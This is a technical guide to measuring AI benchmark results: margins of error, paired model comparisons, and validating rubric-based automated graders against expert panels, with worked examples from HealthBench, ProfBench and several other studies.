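The standard method comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a model's scores across that pool. The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over $n$ questions has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average $\bar{s}$ divides the variance by $n^2$:

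$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the average on the sample and the average over the whole pool. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For pass/fail scores with pass rate $p$, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so near 50% the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{70}} \approx 12 \text{ points}, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{750}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

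for 70 and 750 questions. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

In Nuclear QA, the grades have a standard deviation of 1.60 for Llama 2 and 1.03 for Flan-T5. The standard error of the difference between their means is $\sqrt{(1.60^2+1.03^2)/100}$, or 0.19. Flan-T5's lead in mean grade is also 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. Llama 2's lead of 14 correct answers is about 2.5 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

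These margins are for a model's performance on similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this "generalized accuracy" from "benchmark accuracy", or performance on exactly the questions in the test, in its *New Report* of February 2026. Because the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from variation between a model's repeated answers. Someone who wants to use a model in the laboratory will ask other questions, so they need the wider margin for generalized accuracy. Even that margin doesn't account for topics the question writers left out.

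The usual formula breaks down on small benchmarks. If a model passes all 20 questions, it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed pass rate $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$ is

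$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 passes out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. With 70 questions and a pass rate near 50%, it is almost the same as the interval from the usual formula.

Related questions also widen the margin of error, because a model that knows little about a topic tends to fail all the questions on it. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. If each group of related questions has $m$ questions and scores within a group correlate at $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about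 $1 + (m-1)\rho$, known as the design effect.

For groups of different sizes, the factor is $1 + \rho\sum m(m-1)/n$, summed over the groups. ALDbench has ten questions on molybdenum disulfide and three on one ruthenium precursor. If the scores within each group correlated at 0.3 and all the other questions were independent, the factor would be $1 + 0.3 \times 96/70$, or 1.41, and a margin of 12 points would become 14. The correlation can be much weaker. Qiu found that differences between repositories (collections of code) typically explained only 3.4% of the variance on a set of programming tasks.

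### More graders or more questions?

A second grader per answer reduces the noise in the grades, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. Suppose the quality of a model's answers varies between questions with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and individual grades scatter around an answer's true quality with variance $\sigma_g^2$. With $g$ graders per answer, the variance of the score is

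$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{g}\right)$$

For standard deviations of 0.9 between questions and 0.8 between grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, this gives:

| Questions | Graders per answer | Grades needed | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 | ±0.28 |
| 70 | 2 | 140 | ±0.25 |
| 70 | 7 | 490 | ±0.22 |
| 140 | 1 | 140 | ±0.20 |

Even an unlimited number of graders would only reduce the margin for 70 questions to 0.21. At the rates assumed earlier, an hour to write a question and 15 minutes to grade an answer, adding six graders per answer would take 105 hours. Writing 70 more questions and having one expert grade each new answer would take 87.5 hours and give a smaller margin.

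The formula assumes that a grader's deviations are random. A grader who is always half a point too strict lowers every grade, and adding questions doesn't correct this. The organisers therefore need several graders, even if only a sample of answers gets a second grade to measure agreement. Nuclear QA's single grader could have shifted all four means, although this affects comparisons between models less because the same person graded them all.

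*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports simulations in which, for some comparisons, a fixed budget gave more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses per item than with fewer. Some of the metrics it covers don't behave like a simple average. For example, if a metric measures how close a model comes to the average human rating on each item, noise in that average distorts the result. For an ordinary mean grade, though, spreading the grades over more questions is better.

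### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, the organisers should calculate the difference on each question and then average the differences. The standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}}$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to do well on the same questions. Comparing only the two overall scores ignores it.

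Suppose model A passes 42 of 70 questions (60%) and model B passes 35 (50%). From these totals alone, the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 8.4, which is weak evidence. The individual results could look like either of these:

| | Similar models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 34 | 25 |
| Only A passes | 8 | 17 |
| Only B passes | 1 | 10 |
| Neither passes | 27 | 18 |
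| p-value | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Questions with the same result for both models don't help show which is better, so the exact sign test leaves them out. Its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would divide the remaining questions at least as unevenly. For the similar models, A wins eight of the nine remaining questions, which would be unlikely by luck alone. For the different models, a split of 17 out of 27 would not be unusual.

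In LifeSciBench, GPT-5.5's pass rate was 2.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The standard error of that difference, estimated from the totals, is at most about 2.2 points, so the order of the two could be due to chance. But the two models are far from interchangeable, as Liu and colleagues report that Gemini had the highest mean score of the five models, without a tie, on 214 of the 750 tasks.

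### Asking the same question again

A model may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. If the organisers collect $K$ answers per question and average their scores, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's expected score on a question and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between its answers to the same question. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6. A second answer reduces the variance by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

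In this case, four answers to each of 70 questions give exactly the same precision as one answer to each of 140, but experts have to grade 280 answers instead of 140. Repeated answers are worth collecting when a program does the grading, but with expert graders they mainly make sense when nobody can write more good questions.

Repeated answers help most in paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed results from many models and benchmarks and found that scores usually varied more between repeated answers than they did because of the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and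 4. All the results came from tests with right or wrong answers, so the gain may differ for expert grades.

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes the margin of error too small. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the best result in scBench-Long, passing 16 of 63 runs (three attempts at each of 21 tasks). It succeeded three times on two tasks, twice on four, once on two and never on the other 13. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, but averaging the three runs of each task first gives 7.9. Even this may be too small, because the 21 tasks come from only five studies.

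Lowering the temperature, as ALDbench does, makes a model's answers to the same question more alike but doesn't necessarily make its score more precise. In Miller's example, a model taking a true/false test at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer. The variance between answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for one answer per question at normal temperature. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise.

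The same quantities determine how many questions a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, at a significance level of 5%, the organisers need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between each model's own answers. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for $\omega^2$ and 1/6 for each of the others, the smallest differences that a benchmark can reliably detect are:

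| Questions | One answer per question | Four answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22 points | 15 points |
| 750 | 7 points | 5 points |

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, more than most teams can afford to have experts grade. A benchmark of 70 questions can separate a strong model from a weak one but usually can't rank two models of similar ability. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each question has to provide more information than a pass or fail. Experts' comments on the answers are one source of that information.

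### What a results table must report

- The number of questions, answers per question and graders per answer, with the number of topics or other groups the questions fall into.
- The scoring rule, including any pass mark, cap or penalty, and whether the organisers fixed it before grading.
- The number of answers at each grade, as in Nuclear QA, so that readers can apply another rule.
- The share of answers with a fatal error, separate from the main score.
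- Whether the organisers averaged by question, by expert or by review, and who decided which answers each expert graded.
- A standard error or 95% interval for every score, with the method used. The interval should treat repeated answers and related questions as groups.
- For each pair of models, the average difference per question with its own interval, and the number of questions on which each model did better.
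- The exact model versions, test dates, temperature and tools, and how refusals and empty replies counted.

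## Using automated graders with expert rubrics

A panel's grades cover only the answers that the panel has read, so each new model needs another round of expert grading. To avoid this, many teams now have experts write down what a good answer contains and have a language model check for it:

1. For each question, experts write a list of criteria with points, and other experts review the list.
2. A program sends a language model the answer and one criterion. The model replies that the answer meets the criterion or doesn't, usually with a short reason. The program repeats this for every criterion.
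3. The program adds up the points.
4. Experts judge a sample of the same answers against the same criteria without seeing the model's verdicts, and the organisers compare the two.

After that, the organisers can score a new model without asking the experts for anything. HealthBench and LifeSciBench both use this kind of grading.

The program asks about one criterion at a time because a grader that judges several at once tends to mix them up (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Autorubric*). For example, it might give a fluent answer credit for a number that the answer never gives. Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software also lets the model reply that it can't assess a criterion, and can combine the votes of several graders to reduce random errors.

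### Checking HealthBench's grader

HealthBench has criteria for individual conversations and 34 shared criteria for matters that come up in many of them, such as when to send someone to an emergency department. An answer's score is its points divided by the highest total it could earn, and an answer with serious faults can score below zero. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and reports a negative average as zero. That may be why GPT-4o scores exactly 0.0% in OpenAI's chart for HealthBench Hard, a set of the most difficult conversations. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, and GPT-5 scored 67.2% in 2025.

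OpenAI's standard grader is GPT-4.1. To check it, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met one of the shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these judgements and report that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. This measure starts from an F1 score for the "met" verdicts:

$$F_1^{\text{met}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

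Here $TP$ is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physicians mark as met, $FP$ the number that only the grader marks as met, and $FN$ the number that only the physicians mark as met. The F1 score for "not met" uses the same formula with "met" and "not met" swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

The physicians judged that 77% of the criteria were met. A grader that always replied "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.43.

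To see what a score of 0.709 might mean, suppose physicians mark 77 of 100 criteria as met and 23 as not met. A grader that agrees with them on 66 of the 77 and 13 of the 23 has a macro-F1 of 0.71. It agrees with the physicians on 79% of the criteria overall, but marks 10 of the 23 unmet criteria as met.

Such a grader also makes models look more alike than they are. It gives credit for 86% of the criteria that an answer meets and 43% of those it doesn't. If one model meets 10 more criteria per 100 than another, the grader will mark only about 4 more as met, since 10 × (0.86 − 0.43) = 4.3.

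OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both ranging from 55% to 75%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because different physicians' mistakes partly cancel out over a large panel, whereas an automated grader tends to repeat the same ones. The check also covers only the 34 shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. In a narrow technical field, nearly all criteria are written for individual questions.

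Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or noise. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked necessary information, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This is a good reason to complete vague questions before refining the rubric, although missing information explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

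Changing the grader can change the scores a great deal while barely changing the ranking. For *HealthBench-Psych*, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers from 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. The three rankings were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, but Gemini's scores were 7.7 points above the average of the three graders and Claude's were 4.5 points below it. This 12-point gap is much larger than the 1.7 points separating the five best models, so scores from different graders are not comparable.

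### HealthBench Professional and answer length

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on consultations, medical writing and research for clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

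A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion than a short one, even if much of it is padding. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each score for length:

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score on a scale where 1 is full marks, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100. Shorter answers gain points. *InclusionMed* (2026) specifies that the correction comes before the grades are averaged, and that only the final average is limited to the reporting range.

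The length correction can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a medical model and two general ones, all with their reasoning modes off. For HealthBench Hard, it uses a larger constant, subtracting 7.8 points per 1,000 extra characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. After the correction, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and Sol scored 41.2. Without it, KMed-31B would have scored about 42 and Sol about 39.

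A fixed penalty per character applies equally to useful detail and padding, and the benefit of extra length may not be constant. In *ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 answered the same professional tasks at three verbosity settings. Its average answer grew from about 3,700 to 5,400 and then 7,100 characters, while its score rose from 62.2% to 65.2% and then 66.3%, so the second increase in length helped less than the first. If HealthBench has a similar pattern, a fixed penalty per character lowers the scores of the longest answers too much.

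When HealthBench Professional was released, answers written by physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The physicians had unlimited time and web access, and choosing conversations that were hard for models probably also put the models at a disadvantage. The lead over physicians is therefore substantial, but it measures only how well responses met the rubric criteria. A physician writing to a colleague may leave out points the colleague already knows, and each omission can lose marks. OpenAI also designed both the benchmark and the product that scored highest when the benchmark was released.

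### Bias and cost in ProfBench

ProfBench tests whether a grader scores different developers' models fairly. Its 80 tasks cover physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and each requires something like a report that a junior colleague might write. The 38 professionals who wrote the tasks spent 10 to 20 hours on each one. They could contribute at most five tasks each and could not use language models. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the grading criteria.

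The experts who wrote the criteria then used them to judge answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For each model, Wang and colleagues calculated a grader's bias as the share of criteria the grader marked as met minus the share the experts marked as met. The bias index is the difference between the largest and smallest of the three biases. A grader with the same bias for all three models has an index of zero.

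The table gives some results on the half of the benchmark that the team planned to publish. A positive bias means the grader scored answers higher than the experts did. All columns but the last are in percentage points.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Bias, o3 | Bias, Grok 4 | Bias, R1 | Bias index | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | +3.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | 1.0 | $41.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B, mixed effort | 78.7 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.5 | $0.70 |
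| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.6 | 0.9 | $11.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 75.2 | −6.5 | −10.2 | −5.2 | 5.0 | $20.06 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | −14.5 | −0.7 | −2.1 | 13.8 | $0.56 |

GPT-4.1 scored all three models about five points too high, which hardly affects a ranking. GPT-4.1 nano scored o3 14.5 points too low but was almost accurate on Grok 4, so it could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 nano come from OpenAI, which shows that a grader doesn't always favour its developer's other models.

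Wang and colleagues chose OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B as their standard grader. They set it to reason at length about physics, chemistry and style, and briefly about everything else. They picked these settings after seeing the results on the same data, so its score is probably a little too high, but it did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than a fiftieth of the price. Roughly 3,500 verdicts cost 70 cents, so the cost of grading is no longer a reason to test fewer models.

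The automated graders' verdicts are much less reliable than the experts'. When two further experts judged 1,127 of the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. If half the criteria were met, this would correspond to a macro-F1 of about 96, compared with 79 for the best automated grader. But the standard grader's total scores for the three models were within 1.3 points of the human graders' totals, evidently because many of its errors cancelled out, as they did in SciEx.

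Results also varied between fields. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a macro-F1 of 90 in physics but 68 in chemistry, so a good result in one field is poor evidence that the same grader will work in another.

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2025) uses rubrics to grade research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists wrote 60 tasks, each with a ten-point rubric, and an answer needs at least seven points to pass. GPT-5 grades the answers. At the benchmark's release in December 2025, GPT-5.2 passed 25% of these tasks. Grading errors matter more with a pass mark than with an average score, because one wrong verdict on a one-point item can turn a six-point failure into a pass.

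### Nine graders and ten physicians

The German clinical study by Philipp and colleagues compared automated graders with a larger panel than most studies use. Its questions come from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each question is a sentence with one gap, and the model must supply the missing term without seeing any options. Five models each answered 3,800 questions, giving 19,000 answers to grade.

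All ten physicians judged 200 of the questions. Two judged each of the others, and the tenth physician gave an additional opinion when there was no majority. The physicians could call an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. They did not discuss the answers or train together. On the shared questions, the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61 for whether an answer was correct. The value for difficulty was much lower, at 0.21, but it is Krippendorff's alpha, so the two are not directly comparable.

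Nine language models then judged every answer with the same instructions. The next table compares their verdicts with the physicians' majority view on the 200 shared questions. The last column gives abstentions on all 19,000 answers.

| Grader | Kappa | Raw agreement | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician against the other nine (average) | 0.709 | 88.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | 0% |
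| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% | 0.11% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 4.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 6.41% |

Gemini 3 Flash came close to a typical physician in agreeing with the majority view. Its kappa was 0.694, and Philipp and colleagues got 0.709 when they compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The 95% interval for Gemini's kappa runs from 0.62 to 0.75, so Gemini may also be clearly worse than a typical physician. The physicians' 0.61 does not show that Gemini graded better than they did, because it measures their agreement with individual colleagues. A majority view contains fewer individual slips than one physician's verdicts, so it is easier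 to agree with.

Combining graders did not help. The best group of five models had a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers had chosen that group using the same 200 questions.

Five of the graders had also answered the questions. Four of them rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than graders from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points lower. In five of six comparisons, graders also gave higher ratings to another model from their own family, by 4 to 12 points. The two best answering models differed in accuracy by only 9.4 points, so a bias of this size could reverse their order.

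Philipp and colleagues call this self-evaluation bias, but their method doesn't separate it from general leniency. A grader that accepts 10 points more of every model's answers than other graders do will also accept 10 points more of its own. In HealthBench-Psych, a large apparent self-preference practically disappeared once the researchers corrected for how strict each grader was. A stronger test would measure whether a grader grades its own answers more leniently than those of other models. Until someone runs that test on the German data, organisers can avoid the problem by choosing a grader from a different family than the models they test.

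The automated graders' failure to abstain may be more serious. As the questions got harder, the physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% to 13.7%, while the two graders that agreed with them most never abstained. When a physician abstains, the organisers know to find a specialist. They get no such warning from a grader that always gives a verdict, although it isn't clear that forcing it to abstain more often would make it abstain on the right cases.

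The study is good evidence that a current model can judge short medical terms when it has a reference answer. This task is similar to the answer matching Chandak and colleagues tested, and much easier than judging a page of reasoning about thin-film growth.

### How the choice of experts affects the result

A materials-science benchmark comes closer to that harder task. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had two models write recipes for ten materials. Eight researchers from three institutions marked the 20 recipes from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the procedure. An expert took 23 minutes on average to mark each recipe.

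Kim and colleagues compared several automated graders with all eight experts, and with three experts from the institution whose members were most confident in their marks. The table shows how strongly each grader's overall marks correlated with the experts':

| Grader | Three confident experts | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0.63 | 0.75 |
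| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The August version is the best grader according to the three experts, but the November version is the best according to all eight. With only 20 recipes, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.80 and about 0.26 to 0.84 for 0.63. The reversal could be due to chance, so the study can't establish which version is better.

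The experts' own agreement is also lower than it first appears. The reliability of their average overall mark was 0.75 for the three experts and 0.68 for all eight, but averages over more people should be more reliable. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for a single rater gives

$$r = \frac{R}{n-(n-1)R}$$

which is 0.50 for the group of three and only 0.21 for the group of eight. The three may have agreed because they knew the subject better, or because colleagues at one institution learn the same methods and habits. On whether a procedure was feasible, their reliability was 0.70, while that of the whole panel was −0.58. A negative value means that the experts' marks for the same recipe differed so much that the panel's averages did not distinguish good recipes from bad ones.

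If organisers validate a grader against one close-knit group of experts, they may only learn that its scores match that group's preferences. They should choose experts from more than one laboratory before seeing any results, and publish the grader's agreement with each expert separately.

### A correct answer that the rubric leaves out

An automated grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give a good answer no credit. Suppose a glaciologist with a computer model of snow compaction in mind writes the question "How can we estimate how thick the layer of porous snow at Vostok was in the last ice age?" and three criteria for grading the answers.

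Answer A only recommends such a model and lists its inputs. Answer B proposes measuring nitrogen in the trapped air. Heavier molecules settle towards the bottom of the porous layer, so the excess of the heavy isotope nitrogen-15 grows with the layer's thickness. At Vostok's temperatures, the excess grows by about 0.0054 parts per thousand per metre, so an excess of 0.4 parts per thousand would mean roughly 75 metres. The answer also warns that the measurement misses the top few metres, where wind mixes the air.

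| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a model of how snow compacts into ice | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| States that the model needs past temperature and snowfall | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Warns that the model's settings come from present-day snow | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Many specialists would prefer answer B because it gives a real method with a worked estimate and a relevant warning. Yet experts who checked the grader's six verdicts against the rubric would agree with all of them, and the macro-F1 would be perfect. The mistake becomes visible only if an expert also judges the answer's quality without the rubric.

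The writer could replace the criteria with "proposes a workable method", "states what data the method needs" and "names an important source of error". Answer B would then get full marks. But the grader would have to judge whether a method is workable, and it might give credit to a plausible method that fails. Broad criteria like these accept more good answers than narrow ones, including some the writer did not think of, but they are harder to check and take more expertise to apply. A compromise is to list the known methods and send any other proposal to a specialist.

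This problem occurs in HealthBench, whose criteria often assume a particular country's health system. An answer that gives Japan's emergency number, 119, doesn't meet a criterion that requires another country's number. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 conversations and their rubrics to Japan, then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and the average score changed by less than three points. But 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria changed, compared with 7.3% from random variation between grading runs. Rankings can therefore stay stable even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong.

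### Where grading needs judgement

Automated graders do worst on criteria that require weighing one thing against another. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research assistants on 65 questions about AI research, using rubrics written by experienced researchers. The graders disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts about whether a report listed certain items or went into enough depth, but on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis.

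The choice of grader also affected how the two best assistants compared. With Claude as the grader, Google's assistant met 69% of the weighted criteria and OpenAI's met 62%, a statistically significant difference. With Gemini, the figures were 81% and 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier evaluation with an older Claude model, OpenAI's assistant was ahead by one point.

Szymanski and colleagues showed an early version of this problem in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2024). Dietitians, mental-health specialists and a language model chose the better of two answers. The model agreed with the experts in 68% of cases on diet and 64% on mental health, where random choice would give 50%. Those models are long outdated, and Gemini 3 Flash's results on the German questions show how much graders have improved on factual answers.

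Models don't seem to have improved as much at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models by having them choose between two AI safety research proposals and comparing their choices with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

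TASTE requires an overall preference, which is different from checking whether an answer gives a depth of about 100 metres, so its results don't count against graders that check facts with a detailed rubric. But they are a strong reason not to let a model alone decide whether an experimental plan is promising or an answer about a disputed theory is balanced.

### Validating a grader

Organisers should validate a grader on their own questions, because performance varies so much between fields. A small team could realistically check 60 answers with eight criteria each. At 15 minutes per answer, two experts who both grade every answer would need 30 hours in total, slightly less than the 35 hours they would need to grade one new model on 70 questions.

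1. Choose answers from at least four models of different strengths and from different developers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful check by three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics, but all the answers came from one model. Such a check can't reveal whether the grader favours some models over others.
2. Have the experts give each answer an overall mark before they see the rubric. They then judge each criterion without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's.
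3. Run the grader twice on the same answers and count how many verdicts change. If it can't repeat its own verdicts, it can't agree well with the experts either.
4. Count the four combinations of grader and expert verdicts, separately for each model and each kind of criterion. Calculate kappa or macro-F1 from these counts, along with the grader's bias towards each model.
5. Compare the grader with an expert whom the reference leaves out, as Philipp and colleagues did.
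6. Read the disagreements, and all answers with a high overall mark but a low rubric score. Correct the rubric where it is at fault, then test the grader again on new answers.

The organisers need to set the required level of agreement before they see the results. The clinical-reasoning benchmark accepts its grader if the 95% interval for the grader's macro-F1 includes the physicians' average. This rule makes a grader easier to accept in a small study than in a large one, because fewer answers produce a wider interval. A better rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above a fixed minimum.

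The sample also has to be large enough to measure agreement precisely. *LiveMedBench* (2026) used 50 cases for its check. If a grader agrees with experts on 80% of 50 independent verdicts, the margin of error is ±11 points. For the 480 verdicts in the plan above, it would be ±3.6 points if they were independent, but perhaps ±5.5 because verdicts on the same answer are correlated.

If the grader narrowly fails, graded examples may help. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade university students' chemistry answers, using a separate list of criteria for each question. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of the verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. A much smaller language model that other researchers had trained on this kind of grading reached 86.8%. Training a grader can therefore be worthwhile if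 a field already has thousands of expert verdicts.

An automated grader can be reliable enough for some criteria but not others. It could then check numbers, materials and conditions while experts grade feasibility and balance. If an expert needs three minutes to grade those two criteria for each answer, 70 answers would take three and a half hours.

The validation applies only to the grader version tested, its instructions and the kind of answers in the sample. If the developer withdraws that version, the organisers can test a replacement on the stored expert verdicts, then regrade the old models' answers so that all scores come from the same grader. New models may make new kinds of mistakes, so experts should judge a fresh sample of perhaps 20 answers whenever a new generation of models enters the benchmark.

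## What a score shows about a model's knowledge

Suppose a model averages 4.3 out of 5 on a 70-question benchmark about ice cores. A reader could draw four conclusions from that score, each bolder than the last.

| Conclusion | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model gave good answers to these 70 questions. | Blind grades from several experts who agree reasonably well |
| It would give good answers across ice-core research. | Questions that cover the whole field, a margin of error, and similar results on questions the model can't have seen |
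| It knows the field. | Right answers in any wording, correct use of the same facts in new cases, and a readiness to admit ignorance |
| It can do the field's work. | Results from the work itself, such as a dated core that other laboratories can check |

For practical purposes, a language model knows a fact if it gives it reliably, however the question is worded, and can use it in a case it hasn't met before. No benchmark can settle whether the model knows the fact in the way a person does. Follow-up questions are an easy way to test for practical knowledge. If the model answers that the ice at Vostok is about 3,000 years older than the air trapped in it, the organisers can ask about Law Dome, a coastal site in Antarctica. Snowfall there is heavy, so the snow turns to ice quickly and the difference is only a few decades. A model that has only memorised the Vostok number may give a similar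 one for Law Dome.

Requiring a model to pass each question in several wordings is a stricter test than asking it once, and can distinguish models with the same average score. Suppose two models each pass 60% of the questions in each of three wordings. The first passes the same questions every time, so it passes 60% of them in all three wordings. The second has a 60% chance on every question each time, so it passes only about $0.6^3$, or 22%, in all three. Only the first model has answers that a user can rely on. Grading 20 questions in three wordings takes 15 hours at 15 minutes per answer, so testing a sample this way is practical.

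A single score can also combine knowledge with reasoning. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus got 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra got 50%. A reader who saw only the overall scores, 68% and 64%, couldn't tell that the whole difference is in knowledge.

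### Other explanations for a score

Before drawing any conclusion about knowledge, the organisers should rule out simpler explanations.

| Score | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The prompt didn't ask for what the graders rewarded | Add a sentence on the expected detail and run the test again |
| Low | The settings limited how long the model could reason | Repeat a sample at the highest setting |
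| Low | The model could not look anything up | Run the test with and without search |
| Low | The question was ambiguous | Have a specialist answer it, and ask the model what it assumed |
| High | The model saw the questions in training | Write new questions and alter old ones |
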